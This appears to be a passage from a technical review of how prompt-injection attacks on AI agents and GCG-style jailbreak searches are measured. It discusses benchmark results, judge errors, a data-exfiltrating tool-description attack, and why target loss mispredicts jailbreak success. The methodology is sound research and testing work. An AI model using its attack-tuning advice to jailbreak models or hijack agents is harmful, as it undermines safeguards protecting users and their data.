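Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, describe the main difference between the two benchmarks: InjecAgent scores an agent on prepared inputs, whereas AgentDojo runs the whole task and lets the agent's calls change a sandbox. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested the same six open-weight models on both. These are their results for an ordinary plain-text injection, with the share of user tasks that each agent still completed while under attack on AgentDojo:

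| Model | Attack success, InjecAgent | Attack success, AgentDojo | User tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 50.1% | 1.0% | 16.5% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 6.1% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7% | 5.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 8.5% | 17.5% | 50.9% |
| GPT-oss | 0.0% | 0.3% | 19.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 78.4% |

Llama-4 is by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent and among the safest on AgentDojo. It completed only 22.8% of AgentDojo's user tasks even without an attack, so it may often have failed before reading the injection, or failed at the attacker's task after reading it. In InjecAgent, the first steps are already done, and the agent only has to take the next one or two. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the attackers' goals also differ between the benchmarks, and Qwen-3's results show the opposite pattern.

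GLM-4.5 and GPT-oss, in the last two rows, have the same attack success rate on AgentDojo, but GLM-4.5 resisted the attack while completing most of its users' tasks. GPT-oss completed 66.7% of tasks without an attack and only 19.6% with one. Chang and colleagues attribute this drop to extra tool calls that ended runs early. Some of GPT-oss's apparent robustness on AgentDojo may come from these runs ending early, although its 0% attack success rate on InjecAgent suggests that it resists this injection anyway.

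### A judge of the first response against state checks

Running an agent to the end of a task takes many steps, so a search that tries hundreds of injections has reason to stop each run early. In Hofer and colleagues' version of TAP, a judge (GPT-5-mini) reads the agent's first response after the injection, including any tool calls, and scores it from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, the judge gives credit for intent and partial progress. A clear promise to do what the attacker wants can earn a top score, because an attack with several steps can't be complete after one response. This scale gives the search more information than a yes or no, but the score is also only a proxy for whether the attack succeeds.

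Hofer and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with AgentDojo's state checks. The judge had 100% recall on both models they report, meaning it accepted every attack that really succeeded. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, its precision was 52.3% and its accuracy (the share of all its verdicts that were right) was 53.1%. On GPT-5, its precision was lower, at 29.4%, but its accuracy was much higher, at 85.9%.

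The reported percentages are enough to work out roughly how 100 attempts on each model divide up:

| Verdict and outcome | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted, attack succeeded | 51 | 6 |
| Judge accepted, attack failed | 47 | 14 |
| Judge rejected, attack succeeded | 0 | 0 |
| Judge rejected, attack failed | 2 | 80 |

Most attacks on GPT-5 fail, and the judge correctly rejects most of those failures. These 80 easy verdicts account for nearly all of its accuracy. As with the Gemma-2 responses, a judge that rejected everything would score even higher, at about 94%. The real judge would put the attack success rate on GPT-5 at 20%, while the state checks put it at 6%.

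On Qwen3-4B, the judge accepted about 98 of 100 attempts, so its verdict barely helped predict whether an attack would succeed. Hofer and colleagues note that it often predicted success for attacks that failed during execution. The search may have made this worse by using the same judge to choose its injections.

Correcting the reported rate for judge errors doesn't help much on Qwen3-4B, where the judge accepted 100% of successes and about 96.5% of failures. Because those two percentages are so close, a change of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by nearly 30 points.

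The judge could still save time as a filter. Because its recall is 100%, a tester can discard the attacks it rejects and run only the others to the end, which would avoid about 80% of the full runs on GPT-5. But that recall applies to attacks meant to take over the agent immediately. An attack meant to take effect after the agent finishes the user's task may leave nothing suspicious in the first response.

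### Format failures that look like robustness

In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied an attack of that kind. The attacker offers the agent a tool whose description contains an instruction to finish the user's task and then make one more call, to a tool that records the conversation for the attacker. They tested four models on five servers that connect agents to outside services. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 100% of runs on the GitHub, Mapbox and PayPal servers, and in 0% on the YFinance (market data) and Playwright (browser automation) servers.

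The attack's 0% success rate against GPT-5 on those two servers did not mean that the model was safer there, because it also completed 0% of the users' tasks, with or without the attack. Hu and colleagues found tool calls in an invalid format in its records. They kept the zeros in their tables but attributed them to incompatibility and left these two cases out of their summary of the attack's success. One of these tables also gives a 100% completion rate for GPT-5's ordinary calls to the attacker's server, which seems to conflict with that explanation, since it would mean that GPT-5 could write some valid calls. But the 100% could also be a default for runs with no such calls.

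On each of the three servers where GPT-5 could do the users' tasks at all, it was more vulnerable to the attack than GPT-4o. But the attack's average success rate over all five servers is 60% against GPT-5 and 78% against GPT-4o, so a simple average makes GPT-5 look safer.

Small models often fail in this way. In their first AgentDojo experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and noted that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works. Hofer and colleagues suspect the same of Gemma3-4B, which resisted more attacks than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

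Zhan and colleagues report the attack success rate both among all outputs (ASR-all) and among valid outputs only (ASR-valid). If 40 of 100 outputs are invalid and 15 attacks succeed, ASR-all is 15% and ASR-valid is 25%. ASR-valid is a better guide to how the agent would behave if someone fixed its formatting, provided that the attack would have worked equally often in the invalid runs. That may not hold, because an agent that follows the injection has to write an extra call, which may make it break the format more often.

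The measured success rate also depends on which outputs count as invalid. Zhan and colleagues also excluded outputs in which the agent repeated the user's original tool call. Such a call is well-formed and the agent has not followed the injection so far, so a tester could reasonably count the attack as a failure. It is safest to report both rates along with the share of valid outputs for each attack and model. *Breaking ReAct Agents* uses only valid outputs but checks that their share stayed stable across its attacks, so a change in formatting is unlikely to explain the differences between the attacks.

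### Running the same action as an ordinary request

The best control for these failures is to have the user request the attacker's action directly. In the calendar example, the tester removes the injection and has the user write "Add a team lunch on Friday from 12:00 to 13:00", keeping the same tools, parser and state check. AgentDojo includes this control, which Hofer and colleagues describe as a baseline for what is achievable under the best conditions.

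If the agent adds the lunch in 95 of 100 ordinary requests and in 2 of 100 attacks, it can do the task and nearly always declines to do it for the attacker. If it adds the lunch in only 3 of 100 ordinary requests, the 2% rate under attack is almost no evidence of resistance. For results in between, dividing one rate by the other gives only a rough guide, because an agent under attack also has a second task to handle.

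Success on the users' own tasks is a poor substitute for this control, because those tasks can be much harder than the attacker's. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B completed 11.4% of the YFinance tasks without an attack, but made the attacker's logging call in 89.6% of attacked runs. A tester who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model was too weak to hijack.

The control also exposes badly written attacker goals. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the attacker instructions that GPT-4 had drafted for InjecAgent, found that about 30% lacked details the tool required, and added those details by hand. One instruction was to sell Bitcoin, but it didn't name the currency to sell it for. The agent would have had to ask, and the attack would have failed for a reason unrelated to robustness. In the calendar example, if the tool requires a start time, the agent would have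 to ask for one when told to "add a lunch on Friday", even if the request came from an ordinary user.

Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 often responded to their injections by asking for more details, even when the injection included an instruction not to. They treat this as an effective defence, since the attack only works if the agent acts without further conversation. The control, in which the user makes the same request, would show how specific the defence is to injections. If GPT-5 asks the same questions there, it is being careful about the action in general, and an agent instructed to act without asking might lose that protection.

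Even a passed control doesn't prove that the agent read the injection. Rashidi placed injections in the results of different tool calls and separated failures in which the agent made enough calls to reach the injection but didn't follow it from those in which the run ended too soon. With GPT-4o-mini and the injection in the first tool result, 12 of 20 attacks succeeded, 6 failed after the agent had read the injection, and 2 ended before it did. With the injection in the second result, 4 succeeded, 3 failed after the agent had read it, and 13 ended too soon. The overall success rate fell from 60% to 20%, but among runs that reached the injection it fell only from 67% to 57%, and the 57% is based on just seven runs.

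Rashidi also tested Claude Haiku, and none of the attacks succeeded. When the injection was in the first tool result, Haiku made no tool call in 9 of the 20 runs, so it can't have read the injection in those runs, which leaves 11 relevant trials. With no successes in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 14%, and with 11 it is about 24%. Even 11 may be too many, because Rashidi inferred exposure from the number of tool calls, and agents sometimes called tools in an unexpected order. Searching each run's log for the injected text and counting only the runs in which the model received it is more reliable.

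### Calls with the wrong contents

Some attacks get the agent to make the call but not to put the right information in it. Hu and colleagues measured the two separately. The logging call was supposed to contain four items: the user's question, the name of the server, the server's response and the agent's answer. They required an exact match for the first two and a text-similarity score above 0.75 for the others, and counted missing items as wrong. They calculated the accuracy of these items only for runs in which the agent had made the logging call at the right point, after the last legitimate call and immediately before its answer.

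Excluding GPT-5's two zeros, average accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 95.6% across 18 combinations of model and server. The lowest figure was for Claude Sonnet 4 on Mapbox, where the agent made the logging call in 99.9% of runs but got almost a quarter of the items wrong. Counting calls alone would therefore overstate the attack's reliability for an attacker who needed all four items.

The choice between the two measures can change which attack looks stronger. On GitHub with GPT-OSS-120B, a simpler injection led to the logging call in 87.0% of runs, compared with 84.9% for Log-To-Leak, but its accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 94.1%. Multiplying each attack's two rates gives the share of items across all runs that reached the attacker correctly, which was 73% for the simpler injection and 80% for Log-To-Leak.

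In other attacks, only the contents of the call distinguish success from normal behaviour. Ma and colleagues call an attack parameter injection when it makes the agent call a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose. Suppose the user asks the agent to add the team lunch mentioned in the notes, and the attacker's line in the notes moves it from 12:00 to 15:00. The agent should call `create_event` whether or not the attack works, so a criterion based only on the tool's name would give a high success rate even for notes nobody had tampered with.

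Average accuracy also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across runs. If a tool call has four arguments and the agent gets 75% of them right on average, it may have got three right in every run, or all four right in 75% of runs and none in the rest. An attack that needs all four always fails in the first case and succeeds in 75% of runs in the second. A tester should therefore decide beforehand which arguments the attack depends on, and report the share of runs in which all of them were right.

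## Why an attack can reach a low loss and still fail

An attack with a low target loss can still fail because the model never writes the target text. A loss averaged over many tokens can be low even when the first token is improbable. The attack can also fail after the model writes the target text, if the model then stops, changes the subject or refuses. Conversely, an attack with a high loss sometimes succeeds because the model complies in words the tester didn't choose.

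### When the loss is decisive

If the summed target loss is below ln 2, about 0.693, every target token has a probability above one half and is therefore the most likely token at its position, so greedy decoding must produce the target text.

The threshold of 0.693 applies to the loss summed over the target's tokens. If the loss is averaged instead, the threshold is 0.693/20, or 0.035, for 20 tokens and 0.014 for 50. A reported loss of 0.2 therefore guarantees the target text if it is a sum, but not if it is an average over 20 tokens.

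The guarantee also requires the model to receive the same input and compute the same probabilities when the loss is measured and when the attack is run. Computers round the numbers inside a model slightly differently depending on the hardware, the precision and how many inputs they process at once. If the target token has a probability of 0.501 and another token has 0.499, rounding can reverse their order. Some products also penalize words that have already appeared, which makes a target text that repeats the user's request less likely.

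The scoring pass can also show exactly whether greedy decoding will produce the target text, with almost no extra computation. It returns the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position, so a program can test whether each target token is the most probable one there. If they all are, greedy decoding produces the target text, even if the summed loss is far above 0.693. Otherwise, it departs from the target text at the first token that is not the most probable.

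### How an average hides the first token

Take a target text of 20 tokens with an average loss of 0.2, which makes a sum of 4.0. Here are two ways to distribute that loss:

| | Spread evenly | Mostly on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first token | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Probability of each later token | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Greedy decoding | Writes the target text | Probably begins with another word |
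| Chance of sampling the exact target text | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The last row is the same for both inputs because the summed loss fixes the chance of sampling the exact text at e^−4.0, or about 2%. The inputs differ in what the model writes the other 98% of the time. With the evenly spread loss, 82% of responses begin with the right token, and many of these differ from the target by a changed word later in the sentence. With the concentrated loss, 98% of responses begin with a different token, which could well be "Sorry".

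The loss may collect at the start because the first word usually determines whether the model agrees or refuses, the choice that safety training affects most. After "Sure, here is how to", the rest of the target text mostly repeats the request, which the model can copy from its input. A longer request therefore lowers the average loss. For example, adding 20 tokens with a loss of 0.01 each to the concentrated example lowers the average from 0.2 to about 0.1, while the first token's probability stays at 0.02.

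*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) examined inputs from GCG searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat that had a low loss but failed. It ranked each target token among the model's predictions, with the earlier target tokens supplied. The target tokens ranked at or near the top at every position except the first, where a token that begins a refusal ranked higher. The paper examined only failed attacks on one model, so the result doesn't show how many failures have this cause. But when the first target token isn't the top-ranked token, that is enough to explain the failure, because greedy decoding always picks the token ranked highest.

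Liao and Sun attribute the failures to exposure bias, a known problem with language models trained by teacher forcing. During training, the model predicts each token from correct earlier text, but when it generates, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. In the attack, the low losses at positions 2 to 20 describe how the model would continue after "Sure", so they don't predict its output once it has written "Sorry".

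*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the same problem "token shift". In the paper's pilot experiment with GCG, the input with the lowest loss was not the most successful one. That result fits token shift, but it would also occur if the model wrote the target text and then didn't go on to fulfil the request.

One remedy is to give the first few tokens more weight in the loss, as Zhou and colleagues do. Liao and Sun had tried something similar, but it did not eliminate the failures. Although the extra weight makes the search concentrate on the first token, it is still hard to make an improbable token probable.

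*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) sets a minimum of 0.51 (−ln 0.6) on each token's loss. Once a token's probability reaches 0.6, raising it further no longer lowers the loss, so the search can make progress only on tokens still below 0.6. This also makes the average loss easier to interpret. If it reaches 0.51, every token has a probability of at least 0.6, so greedy decoding produces the target text, whatever its length.

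### After the target text

Suppose the search has solved the first-token problem. The attack's success probability still depends on what the model does next:

P(success) = P(target) × P(success | target) + P(no target) × P(success | no target).

Here P(target) is the probability that the response begins with the target text. P(success | target), or the follow-through rate, is the share of those responses that succeed. P(success | no target) is the share of all other responses that succeed.

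Suppose an input gives the target text a probability of 0.6, and 10% of the responses that begin with the target succeed, compared with 2% of other responses. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068. If the search raises the target's probability to 0.95 and nothing else changes, the target loss falls from 0.51 to 0.05, but the attack's success probability rises only to 0.096. Even a loss of zero would raise it only to 0.1. If the loss stayed at 0.51 but 30% of the responses that begin with the target succeeded, the attack's success probability would be 0.188.

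In a real search, the other terms also change because they all depend on the input. If the new input halves the follow-through rate to 5%, the success probability falls to 0.0485, so the attack is weaker even though its loss improved. The target loss doesn't reflect this drop because it measures only P(target).

Geisler and colleagues give an example from an attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60%, so the summed loss was below 0.51, low enough to guarantee that greedy decoding would produce the opening. The model produced it but continued with a harmless, almost mocking text. They chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

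### Fewer refusals, but nearly as many failures

Zhu and colleagues grouped the 800 GCG responses they had labelled by hand according to the attack's final loss. Attacks with a lower loss led to fewer direct refusals, but incomplete and unfaithful responses became more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

Grouping by loss has a weakness, which is that the attacks with a low loss may come mainly from particular models or requests. Another of their experiments allows a comparison within each model. In one setting, GCG searched for a 20-token suffix to append to the request. In the other, it wrote a whole 40-token prompt from scratch, which gave it more freedom and let it avoid the wording of the request. The target text was the standard "Sure, here is" opening in both. Zhu and colleagues' own judge sorted the responses, and dividing the successes by the responses that were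 not direct refusals gives a rough follow-through rate:

| Model | Suffix: refused | Suffix: succeeded | Suffix: follow-through | Whole prompt: refused | Whole prompt: succeeded | Whole prompt: follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 72.3% | 13.0% | 47% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 42% |
| Llama-3 8B | 45.6% | 12.8% | 24% | 16.2% | 14.1% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 48.3% | 16.8% | 32% | 3.0% | 47.0% | 48% |
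| Gemma-2 9B | 4.0% | 11.2% | 12% | 0.7% | 7.4% | 7% |

Attacks with a suffix succeed at similar rates on the four models, for different reasons. Llama-2 refused most of the time, but the attack succeeded in nearly half the cases where it didn't. Gemma-2 hardly ever refused, but the attack still rarely succeeded. If a better search removed Gemma-2's remaining refusals and the attack succeeded in the same share of non-refused cases as before, its success rate would rise from 11.2% to 11.7%.

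The whole-prompt search removed most of the refusals. Success roughly tripled on Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 but fell on Gemma-2. On Llama-3, refusals fell by 29 percentage points, but success rose by only one point because more of the responses were incomplete or unfaithful.

These follow-through rates are approximate, since a response that isn't a refusal doesn't have to begin with the target text. The change of setting strengthened the search, but it also meant that prompts were written from scratch and didn't have to contain the request, so the model may have had a poorer idea of what to write about. This is also a result of the misspecified objective, because the search could make the opening probable without finding a prompt that conveyed the task.

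Zhu and colleagues then tested how the model continues after the standard opening. They prefilled the opening at the start of the model's response, which sets P(target) to 1 without any search. Direct refusals disappeared, but so many responses were still incomplete or unfaithful that the success rate was not much higher than with GCG. A stronger search for the same opening could therefore not have solved the problem.

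They suggest that developers of newer models may have used the standard opening in safety training, so that the models learned either not to write it or to correct themselves afterwards. Attacks that aim for other openings succeed much more often, which supports this idea. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to prioritize the standard opening because so many attacks aim for it. If they are right, the standard target loss will predict success less well as models are updated, even if the models remain vulnerable in other ways.

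### Prefilling with the attack in place

Prefilling after a plain request measures the follow-through rate for that request. The rate for the attack may differ, because an optimised suffix stays in the input while the model writes the rest of its response and can affect that part too. *AdvPrefix* uses plain requests to choose openings before any attack exists, and treats the result as an approximation.

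*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines more than 1,000 GCG suffixes on Gemma-2, each optimised for a single request. Prefilling succeeded more often with many of these suffixes than with a row of exclamation marks in their place. Since prefilling supplied the opening of the response in both cases, these suffixes must have made the model more likely to continue with the harmful answer after that opening.

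The same study blocked the flow of information inside the model from the suffix to the chat-template tokens after it. Attacks that had previously worked then failed, even when the opening was prefilled. GCG had optimised the suffixes only to make an opening probable, but some of them evidently also affected what the model wrote after the opening. So even if prefilling an opening fails on the plain request, an attack aimed at that opening may still succeed.

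To explain a particular result, a tester can keep the attack in the input, prefill the target text and sample continuations. Suppose the summed loss is 1.2, so the target text has a probability of 0.30 when the model samples at a temperature of 1. If 20 of 50 prefilled continuations succeed, the follow-through rate is about 40%, and responses that begin with the target text contribute 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percentage points to the success rate. If free generation at the same temperature succeeds 30% of the time, the other 18 points, most of the attack's success, come from responses with different openings, which the loss doesn't measure.

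Prefilling is also an efficient way to study rare openings. If the target text has a probability of 1%, a tester would need to sample about 5,000 responses without prefilling to get 50 that begin with it, but only 50 with prefilling.

### Inputs that only get the target repeated

A search can exploit the misspecified objective by getting the model to copy. Language models readily repeat text from their input, so including part of the target text in the input makes that text more probable. In 2024, Thompson and Sklar found that their searches kept rediscovering this trick, which brought the loss close to zero without producing a successful attack. Llama-2 was especially likely to go back to refusing after repeating the target text.

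In the origami example, an attacker might ask how to fold a paper crane and add that the reply's title is "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane". The model copies the title from the input, then refuses to help with origami. It can copy the title without becoming any more likely to give the instructions.

A target text that repeats the request, like that of Zou and colleagues, gives the model more to copy.

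One of the misjudged responses that Zhou and colleagues list repeated the target sentence over and over and never gave an answer. A rule that looks for refusal phrases accepted it because it contained none. Neither the target loss nor this kind of judge detects the missing answer here, so their agreement is weak evidence that the attack succeeded.

It isn't clear how common these reversals are. Zhu and colleagues recorded no incomplete responses from Llama-2 in the experiments above, although their definition of "incomplete" includes responses that announce the content and then decline to give it. The results may differ because Thompson and Sklar's search could insert and delete tokens and use longer attacks. The two teams may also have sorted the responses differently.

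One way to detect copying is to measure the loss on a second opening that means the same as the target text but shares few words with it, such as "These are the steps for making an origami bird". If the attack greatly lowers the loss on the target text but doesn't change the loss on the second opening, it may only be promoting a particular string. This is only a hint, because a model that is ready to comply can also strongly prefer one wording.

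### Success at a high loss

Such preferences are the main reason why attacks succeed at a high loss, since the overconstrained objective does not reward other wordings. Thompson and Sklar report that, for one harmful request without an attack, Llama-3-8B gave "Here" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ as the first token and "Sure" a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Both are tiny because the model was about to refuse, but "Here" was 500 million times more likely. The loss on the first token alone is 12.4 for "Here" and 32.5 for "Sure".

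The probabilities of the possible first tokens also have to add up to 1, so a very likely first token leaves little probability for the others. If an attack makes Llama-3 begin with "Here" 90% of the time, "Sure" has a probability of at most 0.1, and a target text that begins with "Sure" has a summed loss of at least 2.3, however successful the attack is. Longer openings have the same problem. A model that nearly always begins with "Here is a comprehensive guide" has a high loss on "Here is a guide", though either opening would suit an attacker equally well.

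To test whether the wording was limiting the search, Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here is" with "Here is" and ran GCG on Llama-3 again. The final losses were lower. The paper's main text reports consistently higher success rates too, but the caption of the plotted results reports only that they stayed the same or improved slightly. The weaker claim is safer, and it implies that the new wording was easier to elicit but did little to make the model follow through after producing it. It also implies that a lower loss on one target text doesn't show that an attack is stronger than one with a higher loss on another.

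Geisler and colleagues plot a run on Llama 3 8B in which the target loss rose after the attack began to succeed. Their response-based search started with the standard target text as one of its examples. At step 7, a randomly sampled response was harmful, and at step 17 the greedy response was too. The loss on the target text had been falling until then, but afterwards it rose, while the sampled responses became more harmful on average. The search had found a different way to make the model comply, which no longer depended on the target text. This is a single run, which Geisler and colleagues describe as a random example.

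Models sometimes refuse in the first few sentences and then give the answer anyway. The target loss for such a response is high, as it is for a failed attack, because both responses begin with a refusal and differ only in what follows.

Liao and Sun ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 30 requests, and the input with the lowest loss succeeded on 6 of them. When they tried every candidate the searches had scored, they found at least one success for 23 requests. So on 17 requests, the search had found a working input but selected a failing one with a lower loss. Some of the 17 may be errors by their automated judges, which had many chances to mistake a failure for a success. But the searches found thousands of apparently successful inputs per request on average, so a few chance errors can't explain the whole difference.

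### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models, including GPT-OSS-20B, write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning may run to hundreds of tokens and often contains the decision whether to comply, so "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane" comes long after that decision. The way the loss works shows what kinds of error to expect in it as a result. Experiments on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 don't show how large these errors are, because those models all answer directly.

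For such a model, the probability that the answer begins with the target text is

Σ p(reasoning | input) × p(target text | input, reasoning), with the sum over every reasoning text the model could write.

Nobody can compute this sum in a single pass, for the same reason that nobody can add up all successful responses. A search that uses the ordinary target loss has to substitute something for the reasoning.

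An attack search could supply a fixed reasoning text that ends in a decision to help, and score only the answer's opening. Suppose the opening has a probability of 0.9 after that text. But when the model writes its own reasoning, only 5% of cases end in a decision to help, and the opening has a probability of 0.01 in the rest. The true probability of the opening is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.055, so the correct loss is 2.9, but the search computes 0.11. This is the first-token problem on a larger scale, because teacher forcing has supplied the decision that the attack needs to change.

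Leaving the reasoning empty has a similar effect. The search optimises the attack for a model that answers without reasoning, but the deployed model's reasoning may lead it to refuse.

Including the reasoning in the target text would make the loss cover the decision, but it would also make the objective far more overconstrained. A reasoning text of 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.05 has a summed loss of 15, so the model would write exactly that text about three times in ten million. The attacker doesn't need that exact text, because any reasoning that leads to the same decision would work. Averaging over a longer target also makes a single unlikely token harder to detect. If the decision depends on one token with a loss of 5, a probability below 1%, that token adds less than 0.02 to the average over 300 tokens.

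A more accurate method is to have the model write several reasoning texts of its own, append the target text to each, and average the resulting probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the losses instead would give about 4.4 in the example above, compared with the correct 2.9. But this method loses much of the time saved by using a proxy loss, because the model has to generate its reasoning token by token. It can also miss rare cases. If 5% of the model's reasoning texts contain a decision to help, a sample of 20 will include none of them 36% of the time.

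The prefilling test needs the same change. If the tester places the opening at the very start of the output, the model may skip its reasoning, and the test then measures how often the model follows through without reasoning, which is not how it is deployed. The tester should instead let the model finish its reasoning, insert the opening at the start of the answer and sample from there. The tester should also count continuations separately according to whether the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse or to help, because a model that has decided to refuse would rarely write the opening on its own.

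## Testing a loss against measured success

A loss can poorly predict the success of many individual attacks and still be useful on average. To find out whether it is, a tester takes attacks with widely different losses, measures how often each one succeeds, and checks whether the success rate rises as the loss falls. Choosing attacks or combining results carelessly can hide a real relation or create a false one.

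### Running the comparison

The test needs candidates from the whole range of losses. A search returns only its lowest-loss input, so the tester has to save the candidates the search tried, including those it rejected. The tester then divides the losses into bands and draws the same number of candidates from each band before anyone knows which ones succeed.

Test inputs are more informative when they come from several searches with different random seeds. In each round of GCG, all the candidates are copies of the same input with one token changed, so 50 of them contain much less information than 50 independent inputs. Liao and Sun had this problem when they collected successful attacks to train a model that writes new ones. They sampled across loss intervals, expecting more varied examples than sampling within rounds would give.

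Next, the tester freezes the candidates by saving each one as text, rebuilding the full prompt, recomputing the loss and recording the list before generating any responses. The tester should also fix the bands, the judge and the number of responses then. Dropping candidates or moving a band boundary after seeing the results can create a false relation between loss and success.

Each candidate then needs several responses, generated with the deployed model's settings. With 20 responses, a candidate whose true success rate is 30% will usually have a measured rate between 10% and 50%. That is too imprecise to rank two similar candidates, but averages over a band are much more precise. For a fixed total number of responses, testing more candidates with fewer responses each makes the band average more precise, because responses to the same candidate tend to succeed or fail together. Testing 50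 candidates for each of 20 requests, with 20 responses per candidate, requires 20,000 responses per model.

The hand check of the judge should cover every band, because the judge's errors can depend on the loss. In Zhu and colleagues' labels, failures at a low loss were less often plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong. Suppose the true success rate is 10% in both a high-loss band and a low-loss band. If all the failures in the high-loss band are plain refusals and the judge rejects them, it reports 10%. If all the failures in the low-loss band are incomplete answers and the judge accepts 30% of them, it reports 37%. The loss would then seem to predict success well, although it predicts only which failures the judge gets wrong.

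Here is an invented result for one model and one request:

| Summed target loss | Candidates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | 10 | 0% |
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 2% |
| 5 to 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 to 5 | 10 | 26% |
| Below 2 | 10 | 28% |

In this case, the loss is a good way to discard hopeless candidates, but it hardly helps to choose among those below 5.

A rank correlation summarises the same data in one number. The tester ranks the candidates by loss and again by success rate, then calculates how closely the two rankings agree. The usual version, Spearman's, is −1 if every candidate with a lower loss has a higher success rate, near 0 if there is no consistent tendency, and +1 if a lower loss always goes with less success. Without ties, it is

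ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Take five candidates with losses of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 and success rates of 30%, 40%, 20%, 5% and 0%. Ranked from the lowest value up, the losses are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the success rates are 4, 5, 3, 2, 1. The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ is 1 − 228/120, or −0.9. Real data usually have ties, since many candidates never succeed. Tied candidates then share their average rank, and the tester computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

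Ranks suit this comparison because the relation between loss and success rate is rarely a straight line. Lowering the loss from 5 to 3 may change the success rate a lot even if lowering it from 30 to 20 changed nothing. But ranks discard the size of the differences. A correlation of −0.9 could come from success rates that all lie between 1% and 3%, so readers need the table of bands as well.

The tester calculates both results separately for each model and each request, then summarises them, for example by reporting that the correlation was negative for 16 of 20 requests. The tester calculates any confidence interval on the summary using the request as the unit, as for a success rate.

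The last step is to repeat the comparison on requests that were not used in the search or to choose the loss, bands or settings. This matters most if the tester wants to use one attack for many requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tested its single-request GCG suffixes on other harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of them, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Because success varies so much between suffixes, a low loss on the original request is a poor guarantee of success on others.

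### Too narrow a range

If the tester in the example above had kept only candidates with a loss below 5, the success rates would have been 26% and 28%, and the loss would have looked useless. Statisticians call this range restriction. It affects any test that uses only the output of finished searches, because a search removes most of the variation in loss.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect when the relation is a straight line with even scatter. If r is the ordinary correlation over the full range, and u is the spread of the losses in the narrow sample divided by their spread in the full one, the correlation in the narrow sample is

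r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation is −0.7 over the full range, it falls to −0.19 in a sample a fifth as wide. With 50 candidates, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero.

Testing over too wide a range can make a loss look more useful than it is. Adding a few hundred random inputs, which have a very high loss and never succeed, would improve the correlation without making the loss any better at choosing between two finished attacks. The full range is therefore the right test only if the loss will guide a search from the beginning. If it will be used to choose among finished attacks, it should be tested on those alone. It is best to report the results for both ranges.

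For the pilot experiment in *Don't Say No* (2024), Zhou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps, about 1,000 in all. They measured each suffix's success rate over a set of requests, with one response per request, and plotted it against the target loss. Across all the samples, the most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss. The same was true among the 50 suffixes from the last step, whether they judged success by refusal phrases or with the HarmBench classifier.

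The last-step result is the weaker of the two. Those 50 suffixes came from a single round, so they were near copies of each other and probably had similar losses. The plot shows normalised losses, which makes it hard to tell how far apart the raw losses were. The sample from the whole run doesn't have this problem, although its suffixes all came from the same search method.

### Judging a loss by its best candidate

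Both of those results concern only the suffix with the lowest loss. Suppose loss ranked 50 suffixes perfectly by success, except that the two most successful ones were swapped. The rank correlation would be −0.9999, yet the lowest-loss suffix would not be the most successful. Zhou and colleagues show their results as plots, without a correlation coefficient, so their pilot rules out that the loss predicts success perfectly, but the loss could still predict it well.

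Chance also affects which suffix has the highest measured success rate. If 50 candidates all have a true success rate of 20% and each is tested with 20 independent trials, there is an 80% chance that at least one succeeds 8 or more times, an apparent rate of 40% or higher. If the lowest-loss candidate shows 20%, the loss will seem to have missed a candidate twice as good, even though all 50 are equally good. For the same reason, a tester who picks the candidate with the highest measured success needs to generate fresh responses to it before reporting its rate.

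A match between the lowest loss and the highest success is more informative than a mismatch. With 50 suffixes and no ties, a match would happen only about once in 50 tries if loss and success were unrelated. Zhou and colleagues repeated the last-step check with their own loss, which gives more weight to the first tokens and penalises refusal phrases, and this time the suffix with the lowest loss was also the most successful. This is modest evidence for their loss, since they would need more runs to know how often the two match.

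Liao and Sun made a similar observation in 2024, arguing that loss is not a good reference for selecting a suffix. They plotted the loss of every candidate in a GCG search on Llama-2-7B-Chat for one randomly chosen request and marked which candidates succeeded. Some low-loss candidates failed, and at each step many candidates with a higher loss succeeded. However, they add that candidates with a lower loss were more likely to succeed, so the plot is also evidence that loss predicts success on average. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a follow-up to their work, includes an adapted version of the same plot, which is not a second experiment.

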